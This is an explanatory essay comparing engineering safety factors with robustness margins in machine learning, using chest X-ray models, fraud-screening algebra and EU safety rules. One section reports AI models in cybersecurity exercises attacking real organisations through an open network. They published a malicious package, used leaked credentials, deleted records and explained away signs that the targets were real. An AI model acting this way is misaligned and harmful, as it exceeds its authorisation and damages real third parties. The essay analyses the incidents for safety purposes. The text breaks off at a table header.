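# Safety margins in machine learning: how much extra robustness is worth paying for, and when it backfires

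## What a safety margin is, in engineering and in machine learning

In engineering, a safety margin is the capacity a structure has beyond what its intended use requires. For example, a warehouse owner might plan to put at most 10 tonnes on a steel beam under the floor that would fail only at 20. The spare 10 tonnes of capacity aren't needed on an ordinary day, but are there in case somebody misjudged the load or the steel, or made a mistake in the calculation.

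Machine learning models, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, can also have reserves of this kind. A model's intended use is the task and range of conditions for which its developers designed it and a hospital, regulator or other body approved it. In practice, conditions tend to drift outside that range. Developers can train a model to handle this, but the extra capacity requires money and computing, and sometimes makes the model's everyday decisions worse. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what exactly is being measured, which is much less obvious for a model than for a beam.

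### Factors and margins

Engineers state a reserve in two ways. The safety factor is the largest load that does not cause failure divided by the load the structure will meet. The safety margin, in the narrow sense, is the difference between these two loads. The warehouse beam has a factor of 2 and a margin of 10 tonnes. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of a bridge with a factor of 2, which by calculation resists twice the heaviest load it will carry in practice. Some reserves only make sense as differences, such as the minimum distance between aircraft in the air. Builders have added strength by feel since antiquity, but explicit numbers are fairly recent. Hansson traces the term "safety factor" to an 1858 manual by W. J. M. Rankine, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension.

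A safety factor applies to one particular way of failing. The same beam may need one factor against bending permanently out of shape and another against fatigue, the slow damage from repeated loading. "The beam has a safety factor of 2" is shorthand that omits which failure the factor covers.

Hansson, following the standard accounts of structural mechanics, lists five things a safety margin has to absorb: heavier loads than foreseen, weaker material than foreseen, a faulty theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error, for example in the design. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* distinguishes variation in loads and materials, which an engineer can describe with probabilities given enough measurements, from wrong theories and unknown mechanisms, which nobody can describe that way. It is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the chance that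 the calculation itself is wrong.

Even where engineers can estimate probabilities, test data on a material often cannot distinguish between two probability curves that agree in the middle but differ widely at the extremes, where structures break. This is one reason Doorn and Hansson, in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, treat safety factors and probabilistic risk assessment, which has been displacing them, as complements. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, while safety factors account for uncertainties that cannot be given a meaningful probability.

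The size of a safety margin is partly convention. In 1954 two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed setting the acceptable daily intake of a food additive at a hundredth of a dose that did no harm to laboratory animals. Toxicologists now usually explain the factor of 100 as 10 for differences between animals and people, multiplied by 10 for differences among people.

Sources disagree about whether safety factors cover human error. *Safe Design* lists it among the things that factors absorb, while *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* (2021), a conference paper in structural engineering, attributes most structural failures to human error and holds that safety factors by their nature do not cover it. Both seem partly right. A factor of 2 will absorb a 30 per cent error in adding up the loads, but it will not help an engineer who never considered what the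 wind can do to a light, flexible bridge deck. *Factors of safety* (2025), an engineer's blog post, describes the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as this second kind of error, in which the whole profession missed a way of failing because it did not understand the load.

### Four strategies, and reserves as a comparison of risks

Extra strength is one of several ways to make something safe. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety literature and sorted them into inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied these four strategies to machine learning, and Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, developed them further. As an example, suppose a hospital uses a model that reads chest X-rays and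 flags probable pneumonia.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, such as by building an airship that doesn't use hydrogen. In machine learning, Varshney's equivalents are using models simple enough for people to read and removing features that have no causal connection with the outcome. X-ray models have needed the second measure. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a pneumonia model that owed part of its success to incidental details such as hooks at the edges of the images.

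Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it stops working, like a fuse or the dead man's switch on a train. A model can do this by declining to answer and passing the film to a radiologist. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that a model can still give a confident answer on a film unlike anything in its training data. Models are usually least confident near the boundary between two answers, but distance from that boundary means very little where there were no training examples. The two authors would therefore always send cases with rare combinations of features to a person. Procedural safeguards, which sit outside the system's core function, include audits, staff training, posted warnings and, for machine learning, software that helps non-specialists avoid mistakes in setting up a model.

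For safety reserves, Varshney offers a formula. Let θ stand for whatever the developers do not know about the conditions of use, such as which scanner the films will come from. Write *R*(*h*, θ) for the risk of model *h* under θ, meaning its average penalty for wrong answers, and *R*\*(θ) for the risk of the best model that anyone could have built knowing θ. The developers then choose *h* so as to keep down one of these two quantities:

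$$\max_{\theta}\frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^{*}(\theta)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_{\theta}\big(R(h,\theta)-R^{*}(\theta)\big).$$

The ratio of a model's error rate to that of the best possible model corresponds to a safety factor, and the difference between the two rates corresponds to a safety margin. In an invented example, a model gets 3 per cent of films from an old scanner wrong, where the best possible model would get 1 per cent wrong. With a new scanner, the figures are 26 and 20 per cent. The old scanner is the worse case by ratio (3 against 1.3), but the new one is worse by difference (6 percentage points against 2). Two teams with the same model could therefore work on different scanners because they chose different measures.

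Using the *max* also differs from ordinary training, which minimises average error. Varshney uses it because a medical model may serve only a handful of patients, and for them the largest error matters more than an average over thousands of cases.

Varshney's ratio corresponds only loosely to an engineering safety factor, though. A beam's safety factor compares capacity with demand, and higher is better. Varshney's ratio compares a model with an ideal rival, so its best possible value is 1 and higher values are worse. It measures how much the developers might regret their choice. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) defines a safety margin as the difference between a model's performance on its training data and its performance in the open world. That is also a shortfall, so a large margin is bad. Neither definition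 measures how much worse conditions can get before the model fails, which is what an engineer would want to know about a beam. Measuring that requires a definition that includes the conditions.

### Robustness as target, modifier, domain and tolerance

Freiesleben and Grote, two philosophers at the University of Tübingen, supply one. To call a model "robust" and stop there, they argue, is to leave the claim unfinished. Four things need filling in. The *target* is what should stay stable, for instance the model's accuracy in use. The *modifier* is what changes, for instance the source of the films. The *domain* is the set of changes that count, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move. The target is robust to the modifier if no relevant change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols:

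$$\text{for all } m\in D_M:\quad d_T\big(T,\;T|_{do(M=m)}\big)\le\alpha_T$$

Here *T* is the target, *M* the modifier, *D*<sub>M</sub> the domain, α<sub>T</sub> the tolerance, and *d*<sub>T</sub> a measure of distance between two values of the target. The expression *do*(*M* = *m*) comes from the literature on causality and means that somebody sets the modifier to *m* rather than just observing that value. In the hospital example, this means swapping the scanner, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how much accuracy changes. The claim is true if accuracy would hold after such a swap, even if nobody carries it out.

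Because the definition includes the words "for all", one bad scanner in the domain is enough for a model to fail it, however rare that scanner is. An estimate of uncertainty would give the scanner little weight. The definition also covers only change, not quality, so a classifier that called every patient healthy would have perfectly stable output. (Researchers use the term *excessive invariance* for a model that keeps its answer when the right answer has changed.) Freiesleben and Grote therefore treat good performance under training conditions as a precondition for discussing robustness usefully. They also rule out a universal domain, because every model performs worse under some conditions.

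A model can be more robust than necessary by having a wider domain or a tighter tolerance than the task requires. Suppose a hospital requires that accuracy fall by no more than 5 percentage points on any of the three types of scanner it owns. One supplier offers a model that stays within 5 points on eight types, and another offers a model that stays within 2 points on the hospital's three. The first model has a wider domain, which protects the hospital if it has misjudged which scanners it will use. The second has a tighter tolerance, which helps if mistakes prove more harmful than the hospital assumed, but its accuracy may collapse on a fourth type of scanner.

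The wider domain is more like the beam's spare 10 tonnes. It is also what "safety margin" usually means for a model, the amount by which the conditions it can withstand exceed those its intended use requires. A tighter tolerance is more like a floor that sags 2 millimetres where the building code allows 5. For any given model, a more generous tolerance lets more conditions into the domain, so a claim about how many scanners the model can handle means little without the permitted drop in performance.

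### The X-ray model meets a new scanner

Now the hospital replaces its X-ray machine with one from another manufacturer. Manufacturers process the raw signal with different reconstruction algorithms, so the texture of the image changes, as *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) explains. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Shifts also come from differences in imaging protocols, hospitals and patient populations, and from the passage of time, according to *From Adults to Children* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models.

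Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, distinguish two kinds of shift that call for different remedies. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different, but the correct answer for a given input stays the same. A new scanner mostly causes this kind of shift. In a label shift, the proportions of the correct answers change, as when a model trained on summer X-rays is used in winter, when pneumonia is more common.

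To measure the effect of a shift in data, Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven model designs on each of four public collections of chest X-rays, three American and one Spanish, and tested every model on all four. The models performed substantially worse on collections they hadn't been trained on. A separate classifier, trained to identify which collection an image came from, was right almost every time, so the images evidently contain information about their origin that a diagnostic model can use. But the hospitals differ in patients, labelling and much else, so the comparison cannot show how much of the drop is due to the scanner.

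Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, come closer. Using only the Spanish collection, they trained pneumonia classifiers on films from one maker's machines and tested them on films from another's, after matching the test groups for age and for the share of patients with pneumonia. Average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, fell substantially in one direction between the two makers and rose in the other. A hospital therefore cannot infer the effect of moving from scanner A to scanner B from another hospital's experience of moving from B to A.

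A second group of terms describes small changes that someone makes to an input to cause a mistake. The perturbation size, ε, is the largest change, on a chosen measure of distance, that a model should withstand. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 255 (white) and ε is 4, an attacker may lighten or darken every pixel by up to 4 steps, which a radiologist would probably not notice. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the strongest attack within ε that the testers tried. If the model reads 900 of 1,000 films correctly, and still reads 600 of those correctly under every attack tried at ε = 4, its ordinary accuracy is 90 per cent and its robust accuracy is 60 per cent.

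For adversarial robustness, the safety factor can be calculated as it is in engineering. If the intended use requires withstanding perturbations of size ε = 2, and robust accuracy is still acceptable up to ε = 4, the safety factor is 2. Testers only know about the attacks they ran, so the measured factor is an upper bound on the true one. Mohseni and colleagues warn in their taxonomy that many attacks work by calculating which pixel changes raise the error fastest, so a model that makes this calculation difficult may look robust merely because the attack fails. They recommend testing with several strong and varied attacks at once.

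A safety margin against one kind of alteration doesn't show that there is a margin against another. Stammel and colleagues applied the usual stress tests to their films, such as changes in brightness, contrast, sharpness and blur, and compared the results with the effect of a real change of scanner. Where the real change did serious damage, every stress test underestimated it. Across 18 trained classifiers, the best of these tests correlated with the real effect at 0.30, against 0.93 for artificial images that imitated the other maker's machines. The tests used fixed alterations rather than attacks, so they don't directly measure how useful robust accuracy at some ε is when the scanner changes. The program that made the artificial images also had to learn from real films taken on the target scanner, and a hospital may not have such films before the machine arrives.

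### Where a beam is a poor guide

In simple cases, load can be measured on a single scale, so a beam that holds 12 tonnes will also hold 11. Ramsey (2019), in a NASA report, derives safety factors for structures under combined loading, where engineers need "interaction equations" to account for the effect of one stress on another. But those engineers still know which stresses they are combining, and the equation gives them a single safety factor.

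No comparable equation exists for X-rays. The differences between an old scanner and a new one don't lie on a single scale, and nobody knows how to combine a change in texture, a younger group of patients and a different exposure setting into one measure. Often the hospital cannot even identify the condition it wants the margin to cover. The Spanish collection, for example, records who made each machine, but the reconstruction algorithm may vary between machines from the same maker. A model can have a large margin for one kind of change and none for another, and a single robustness figure doesn't show this. Perturbation size provides a scale only for the kind of change it measures.

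The other difference is that a safety margin can worsen a model's ordinary performance. A stronger beam uses more steel and takes up more room, but it rarely carries its ordinary 10 tonnes any worse. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to cause the largest error, can lower its ordinary accuracy. Freiesleben and Grote mention one suspected reason, that the defence restricts the features available for prediction. Patients whose films nobody tampered with then get less accurate results. Hansson's encyclopedia entry gives a closer comparison than the beam, that of a tree with a thick stem. The tree can survive a storm even after insects have damaged it, but it may lose the competition for light to taller, more slender neighbours.

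## Why build a model to withstand more than its intended use requires

A safety margin can reduce a model's ordinary accuracy, so developers need a reason to add one. The usual reason is that developers sometimes misjudge, before anyone uses a model, which conditions it must handle. Testing often misses the mistake because the testers share the developers' assumptions. Developers then discover it only when the model is in use, and by then some of the harm may be permanent. A model that can handle more than its developers planned for is less likely to do harm before they notice the mistake.

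The argument depends on all of these steps. If testing reliably exposed wrong assumptions, developers could correct them before release, and a margin would add little. If every error were easy to reverse, they could release the model, watch what happened and repair it. That approach is sensible for a system that recommends films, where errors do little harm, but harder to defend for one that screens patients or can access other people's computers.

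### Conditions the developers misjudged

Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, studied how a Google system that screens for diabetic retinopathy worked in 11 clinics in Thailand. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't treated in time. Nurses photograph the back of the eye, and the system grades the photograph. It had performed about as well as specialists on images collected earlier, but in the clinics it rejected 393 of the 1,838 images from the first six months, or 21 per cent, as too poor to grade. Only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. In a bright room pupils stay small, and the photographs come out dim. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, a trip that screening was supposed to spare most of them.

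At least the system returned no answer instead of a guess. Anyone visiting the clinics beforehand could have noticed the lighting, so the case is better evidence that developers misjudge conditions than that a margin is the only remedy. But a visit only helps with the clinics someone visits and what they think to check. Slow internet connections also delayed the screening.

Misjudgements of this kind are especially likely in machine learning. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why. The training data in effect specify what a model should do, and nobody can collect an example of every combination of inputs. Training also tends to reduce accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones. A model from a university hospital can therefore make more errors at a hospital for military veterans if many patients there are of a kind that was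 rare in the training data, even though every type of patient was represented. Many settings are also "open worlds", where new kinds of vehicle or disease appear even within the conditions the developers specified.

A margin is useful even when a model is meant to stop working outside its planned conditions, because the check that detects those conditions can miss some cases. A car might drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and good weather. It then needs some way of recognising fog, and if it uses a camera and another trained model, that model will make mistakes too. Detecting unfamiliar objects has a similar problem. The National Academies explain that a model learns only the features its training task requires, so an object that differs from the familiar ones in some other respect can look familiar.

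### Errors that testing did not reveal

Chest X-ray models built early in the Covid pandemic had a problem that ordinary testing was bound to miss. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined models of this kind. The films of Covid patients came from one public collection and most of the films of other patients from another. On held-back films from the same sources, the models scored about 0.99 on a scale where 1 means ranking every sick patient above every healthy one and 0.5 is chance. On films from other hospitals, their score fell to between 0.7 and 0.8.

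The models had partly learned to recognise which collection a film came from. One clue they used was the amount of space above the patient's shoulders, which differed between the two collections but has nothing to do with Covid (Vandenburgh, *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, 2023). The models also did worse on artificial images that DeGrave and colleagues made by combining healthy lungs with the background of a Covid patient's film.

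Holding back more films from the same two collections for testing would not have exposed the shortcut, because the shortcut worked on those films too. A model that relied on it more heavily might even have scored higher.

These models arguably had no reserve to speak of because they weren't properly doing the intended task, but that is another reason to ask for a margin, since testing for one can expose the problem. If a hospital requires a model to work at three other hospitals, even though it plans to use the model only on its own films, it has a good chance of discovering that the model has been relying on the shoulders in the images. Engineers similarly load a new bridge beyond its rated weight before opening it. They don't expect such heavy traffic, but the extra load can reveal a bad weld that would otherwise show up later under ordinary traffic.

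### A simulation connected to the internet

Before releasing new models, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs cybersecurity exercises in which a model has to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In September, its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident and a much fuller analysis. An outside partner had built all the exercises. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

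In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used one system's leaked credentials to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Nobody can undo the release of data once it has left a company, and an intruder can keep using a leaked password until someone changes it.

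The incidents also went unnoticed for a long time. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic identified it only in August, after a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct on this scale. Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution.

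Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been isolated as intended, and in July it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September it had changed its mind. The models had evidence that the systems were real, and tended to disregard it or explain it away. To study this, researchers restarted the models from points partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Making it clearer that the network was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

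These experiments come close to measuring a safety margin. The intended use was attacking machines on a network that the developers wrongly believed was closed. The experiments varied how obvious the error was and recorded whether the model still did harm. By this measure, Mythos 5 had very little margin. In a simulated version of its incident, it took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring how they would behave on a real network.

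Securing a model's surroundings is often the cheapest protection when developers can do it. Isolating the network would probably have been the cheapest here too, but someone had already tried that and failed. The case for building a margin into the model is that it still helps when isolation fails.

### Correct answers that could easily have been wrong

The argument so far has been about harm, but Vandenburgh reaches a similar conclusion by asking when people are entitled to trust a model's output. Vandenburgh thinks the common answer, that the model must be right often enough, is too weak. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a model that never detects it is right 98 per cent of the time, yet its output is no reason to send a patient home. On this account, trusting an output means acting on it without investigating further, which requires knowing that it is correct.

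Being right is not enough for knowledge. Someone who glances at a stopped clock showing 8:14 will have the right time if it happens to be 8:14, but a minute later the same clock would have misled them. Many philosophers therefore add a condition that they call *safety*: a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. For a model *f* in situation *w*, the condition can be written

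$$\text{for all } w' \text{ with } d(w,w')<r \text{ and } f(w')=f(w):\quad f(w')\text{ is correct in } w'$$

Here *d* measures how different two situations are, and *r* sets how different a situation can be and still count as one that could easily have happened. In words, the model's answer must be right in every similar situation where it would give that answer.

This resembles a test of robustness within a perturbation size, but the distance is between situations, and Vandenburgh warns against measuring it in pixels. A patient could easily have stood a few centimetres to the left, and nearly every pixel of the X-ray could then have been different. A hacker might also replace a healthy patient's film with an exact copy of a Covid patient's. The two films would be identical, but a great deal would have to go differently for that to happen.

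Vandenburgh's main example is a model that distinguishes Covid patients from healthy ones but also labels SARS, a related disease, as Covid. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one hospital has 200 Covid patients and one SARS patient. The model makes 201 Covid diagnoses, and one is wrong. At a second hospital, with 200 Covid patients and 50 SARS patients, the same model makes 250 Covid diagnoses, and 50 are wrong. The model diagnoses all 200 Covid patients correctly at both hospitals, but a doctor at the second who looks at one of those correct diagnoses doesn't know that the patient has Covid, because it could easily have been a patient with SARS.

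The same reasoning limits how much robustness a model needs. A visitor to an ordinary zoo knows that the animals in the zebra enclosure are zebras, even though someone could have put disguised mules there. Nobody demands that human eyesight detect such a trick. Vandenburgh argues that a model likewise needs to withstand deliberate manipulation only where someone is likely enough to attempt it, and that even there, securing the inputs may work just as well. More generally, users are entitled to expect robustness only to shifts that are likely in deployment.

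This limit still leaves room for a safety margin, although requiring robustness only to the shifts developers expect seems to cover no more than the intended use, properly described. In the SARS example, whether the diagnoses can be trusted depends on which patients actually come to the hospital. If the developers expected no SARS patients and 50 arrive, the diagnoses are unsafe. Developers who know that their forecasts are sometimes wrong therefore have to cover more conditions than they expect, to have a decent chance of covering those that occur. They can still ignore remote possibilities. Vandenburgh refers to a threshold for how probable a condition must be before it counts, but doesn't set one.

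### Margins in company frameworks and EU rules

People who write rules for AI have begun to ask explicitly for margins, but they too have mostly avoided numbers. Several companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for keeping the risks of their most capable models acceptable. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading these from A to F on seven criteria. One criterion is robustness, which here means how well the framework allows for changes in the risks and for failures of the company's own tests and safeguards. Its first indicator is whether the framework contains "adequate safety margins". For example, a company could introduce safeguards before a model reaches the level of capability that calls for them, or use safeguards strong enough for a more capable model. The rubric also warns that the cost of such measures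 may be out of proportion to the risk they remove.

The European Union's version, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, carries more weight. Its safety chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), deals with "systemic risks", the large-scale harms that the most advanced models might cause. A company that follows the code has to define measurable tiers of risk, based on what its models can do, and include a safety margin when it decides whether each risk is acceptable. The margin has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take account of uncertainty about the source of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. A model may become more capable after the company has assessed it, the assessment may miss some of what the model can do, and someone may get around the safeguards or switch them off.

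This is fairly close to Hansson's list of what a margin in a building has to allow for. A model that gains abilities after its assessment is like a heavier load than the engineer foresaw, and a safeguard that fails is like weak steel. The company must also describe its margins in a report on the model to the EU's AI Office, and include the foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasoning would no longer hold.

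The code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, while others have to show this by different means, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The Act's obligations are mandatory, and since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce those that apply to general-purpose models. It may demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, reports Mätzler, a lawyer, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

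The code lets each company choose the size of its margin. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies also choose how much risk they find acceptable, but must set that level in advance so that they can't relax it as a release date approaches. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework based on the code that keeps the same open wording, listing "appropriate safety margins" among the properties of a good evaluation.

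In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025), of NASA's Ames Research Center, proposes a different approach, drawn from aviation. When ordinary aircraft software fails on a strange input, engineers treat the failure as a fault in the requirements, which should have stated what the software must do with such inputs. Pai would treat trained models the same way. The specified domain would include abnormal and extreme inputs from the start, and failures on them would count towards the same maximum error rate as failures on normal ones.

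The advantage is that developers can no longer call a model accurate and leave its fragility for a separate report. They have to decide how often a dirty lens or a half-hidden sign will occur, and test for it. In the terms used here, though, this enlarges the intended use. It turns part of the margin into a requirement, but only for abnormal inputs that somebody has thought of. The specification of a trained model is always incomplete, so a developer who wants protection against conditions outside it still needs a margin beyond the larger domain.

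### Whether a margin against the unknown has a size

Calling a safety margin "adequate" or "appropriate" is open to objection because someone calculating a margin has to measure what a system can withstand and what its use requires on the same scale. It is hard to see how anyone could do this for a condition nobody has imagined. A company could then call any precaution a safety margin, and a regulator couldn't show that it was too small.

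A safety factor needs a quantity to multiply or divide, and nobody has one for a change of lighting. Engineers might reply that their own factors are partly conventional too, like the factor of 100 for food additives, but the toxicologists who proposed that factor had a dose to divide by 100.

A better reply is to measure the margin by the effect on the model, without specifying the cause. The warehouse beam's spare 10 tonnes will hold up an unforeseen load wherever it comes from. A model's margin can be measured similarly, in error rates. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The system examines 12 successive camera images and confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least 6. To meet the safety target, it must miss a sign in no more than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. If errors on the 12 images were independent, the model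 could miss the sign in 12.4 per cent of images and the system would just meet the target. Pai sets the model's limit at 10 per cent. By the same calculation, the system would then miss about one sign in 20,000 operations, a quarter of the rate the target allows.

The gap of 2.4 percentage points is a margin for errors from any cause, whether rain or a faded sign. To allow for error in the testing, Pai lets the measured error rate differ from the true one by at most half the gap, 1.2 points. Keeping the difference that small with high confidence takes at least 26,393 independent test images.

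The weak point is the assumption that successive images of one sign are independent. Pai acknowledges that they are not. Fog that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. Pai uses the assumption to set the requirements and says that developers must check the finished system on realistic sequences. An error rate of 10 per cent is harmless here if the errors are spread evenly over all images, but if they are concentrated in one foggy morning, the system misses every sign that morning.

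Company frameworks can apply the same idea to capability. Suppose a company scores its models from 0 to 100 on a dangerous skill and considers strong safeguards necessary at 60. If outside testers later scored its earlier models 5 to 12 points higher than the company had, it could introduce the safeguards at 48. The 12-point margin would cover poorly written test questions, tools that users add later and causes nobody has identified, provided that future errors are no larger than past ones. The EU code (Samwald and colleagues) includes a related instruction for companies to consider how accurate similar assessments have been.

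So a margin against unknown conditions can have a size, but nobody can calculate whether it will be enough. An unknown condition may have a larger effect than any in the record, or an effect that the chosen scale doesn't measure. The Covid models' scores fell by more than a margin of a few points would have covered. A score for hacking skill, however large the margin, would not have shown that Mythos 5 would keep attacking after signs that its targets were real.

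A regulator can still check the margin. Martino Lena complains that AI companies decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing without having to disclose these as decisions. When a company publishes a margin of 12 points, along with the scale and the past errors it is based on, others can examine that decision and ask for a larger margin if the next model exceeds it.

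## Calculating whether extra robustness pays and how much to buy

Publishing the size of a margin lets outsiders examine it but doesn't show whether the margin is worthwhile. To decide that, a developer has to compare the harm that extra robustness would prevent with its drawbacks, including any mistakes it causes under ordinary conditions. The comparison is easiest when choosing between two finished models. Choosing the size of a margin takes more mathematics and more assumptions about how bad conditions can get.

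### When a hardened model breaks even

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) give a simple test for models that face deliberate attacks. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen card payments, and some fraudsters disguise their payments to fool it. The model's ordinary accuracy is *A*, and a share *p* of all payments are attacks. Hardening lowers ordinary accuracy by *z*. An ordinary mistake, such as blocking an honest customer, costs the bank *c*<sub>n</sub>, and a mistake on an attack costs *c*<sub>a</sub>. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that no attack on the hardened model does. The hardened model still makes mistakes on attackers' payments at the same rate as on other payments.

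The ordinary model's expected cost per payment is then

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p$$

and the hardened model's is

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)+D.$$

Here *D* is the extra cost of building the hardened model, divided by the number of payments it will screen. Subtracting one line from the other shows that hardening pays when

$$c_a\,p\,(A-z)>c_n(1-p)\,z+D.$$

The left side is the value of the attacks that the hardened model catches and the ordinary one misses. The right side is the cost of the extra mistakes on legitimate payments, plus the premium.

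If both kinds of mistake cost the same and there is no premium, the condition simplifies to *Ap* > *z*. In the example Raff and colleagues give, the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of its inputs are attacks. Hardening can then lower accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points, so the hardened model has to be at least 94.05 per cent accurate. Counting mistakes gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 payments, the ordinary model gets 495 of the 9,900 legitimate payments and all 100 attacks wrong, for a total of 595 mistakes. A hardened model that is 94.05 per cent accurate also makes 595 mistakes.

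With a premium and equal costs *c*, hardening pays when *c* > *D*/(*Ap* − *z*). Raff and colleagues state the same result, but it doesn't follow from the equation they print before it, which has a minus sign instead of a plus in front of the cost of attacks on the hardened model. With the minus sign, the bank would save money every time the hardened model got an attack wrong.

If *z* is larger than *Ap*, the denominator is negative, and no cost of error is high enough to justify hardening. When 1 per cent of payments are attacks, this happens if hardening lowers accuracy by a percentage point or more. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build hardened models. Their equations imply that hardening helps most when the ordinary model is most accurate, although they write the opposite. The accuracy loss a company can accept, *Ap*, rises with *A*, because a more accurate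 model, once hardened, gets more of the attacked payments right.

The case against hardening depends heavily on the assumption that the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, which Raff and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. They give the example of a model that approves a loan by mistake. An ordinary borrower may repay it, or a court can order repayment, but an attacker may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate. Approving the attacker's loan could cost the lender orders of magnitude more.

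Suppose a model with 95 per cent accuracy loses 5 points through hardening, with one attack per 1,000 payments and no premium. In 100,000 payments, hardening prevents 90 of the 100 mistakes on attacks but adds 4,995 mistakes on the other 99,900 payments. It therefore pays only if a mistake on an attack costs more than 55.5 times as much as an ordinary one. If blocking an honest customer costs the bank a dollar, the average successful fraud has to cost more than $55.50. That threshold is easy to meet for card fraud, but would be hard to meet for spam.

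A premium raises the average fraud cost at which hardening pays, by an amount that depends on how much the bank uses the model. If hardening adds $500,000 to the cost of training and the model screens 10 million payments before the bank replaces it, *D* is 5 cents per payment and the average fraud has to cost $111. With 100 million payments, it has to cost only $61.

Of all these quantities, *p* is usually the hardest to know. It helps to solve the condition for it:

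$$p>\frac{c_n z+D}{c_a(A-z)+c_n z}$$

Suppose a mistake on an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the other numbers stay the same, and there is no premium. Hardening is then worthwhile when more than about one payment in 1,800 is an attack. A bank that couldn't estimate *p* to within a factor of 5 might still know whether *p* was above or below that threshold.

The same algebra works without an attacker if *p* is the share of inputs that arrive under conditions the developers misjudged, such as the 21 per cent of photographs that Google's system rejected in the Thai clinics. With that *p*, 95 per cent accuracy and equal harm from each kind of error, a developer could give up 20 points of ordinary accuracy and still break even. The real figure would be lower, since rejecting a photograph does less harm than grading it wrongly. Attacks on most models are much rarer than poor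 lighting, so a model may well need hardening against poor lighting but not against fraud.

### The assumption that every attack succeeds

Hardening looks best under the assumption that attacks always fool the ordinary model and never fool the hardened one. If hardening fails the test even then, the bank can be fairly confident in rejecting it. If it passes, the bank should check how much of the result depends on that assumption.

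To do this, let *R*<sub>o</sub> be the share of attacked payments that the ordinary model gets right, and *R*<sub>h</sub> the share that the hardened model gets right. The condition becomes

$$c_a\,p\,(R_h-R_o)>c_n(1-p)\,z+D.$$

Raff and colleagues in effect set *R*<sub>o</sub> to 0 and *R*<sub>h</sub> to *A* − *z*. The table keeps the earlier numbers (95 per cent accuracy, a loss of 5 points, one attack in 1,000, no premium) and changes only these two shares. A figure of 47.5 per cent means that half the attacks on the ordinary model fail and the model gets its usual 95 per cent of those payments right.

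| Attacks the ordinary model gets right | Attacks the hardened model gets right | Break-even cost of an attack mistake, in ordinary mistakes |
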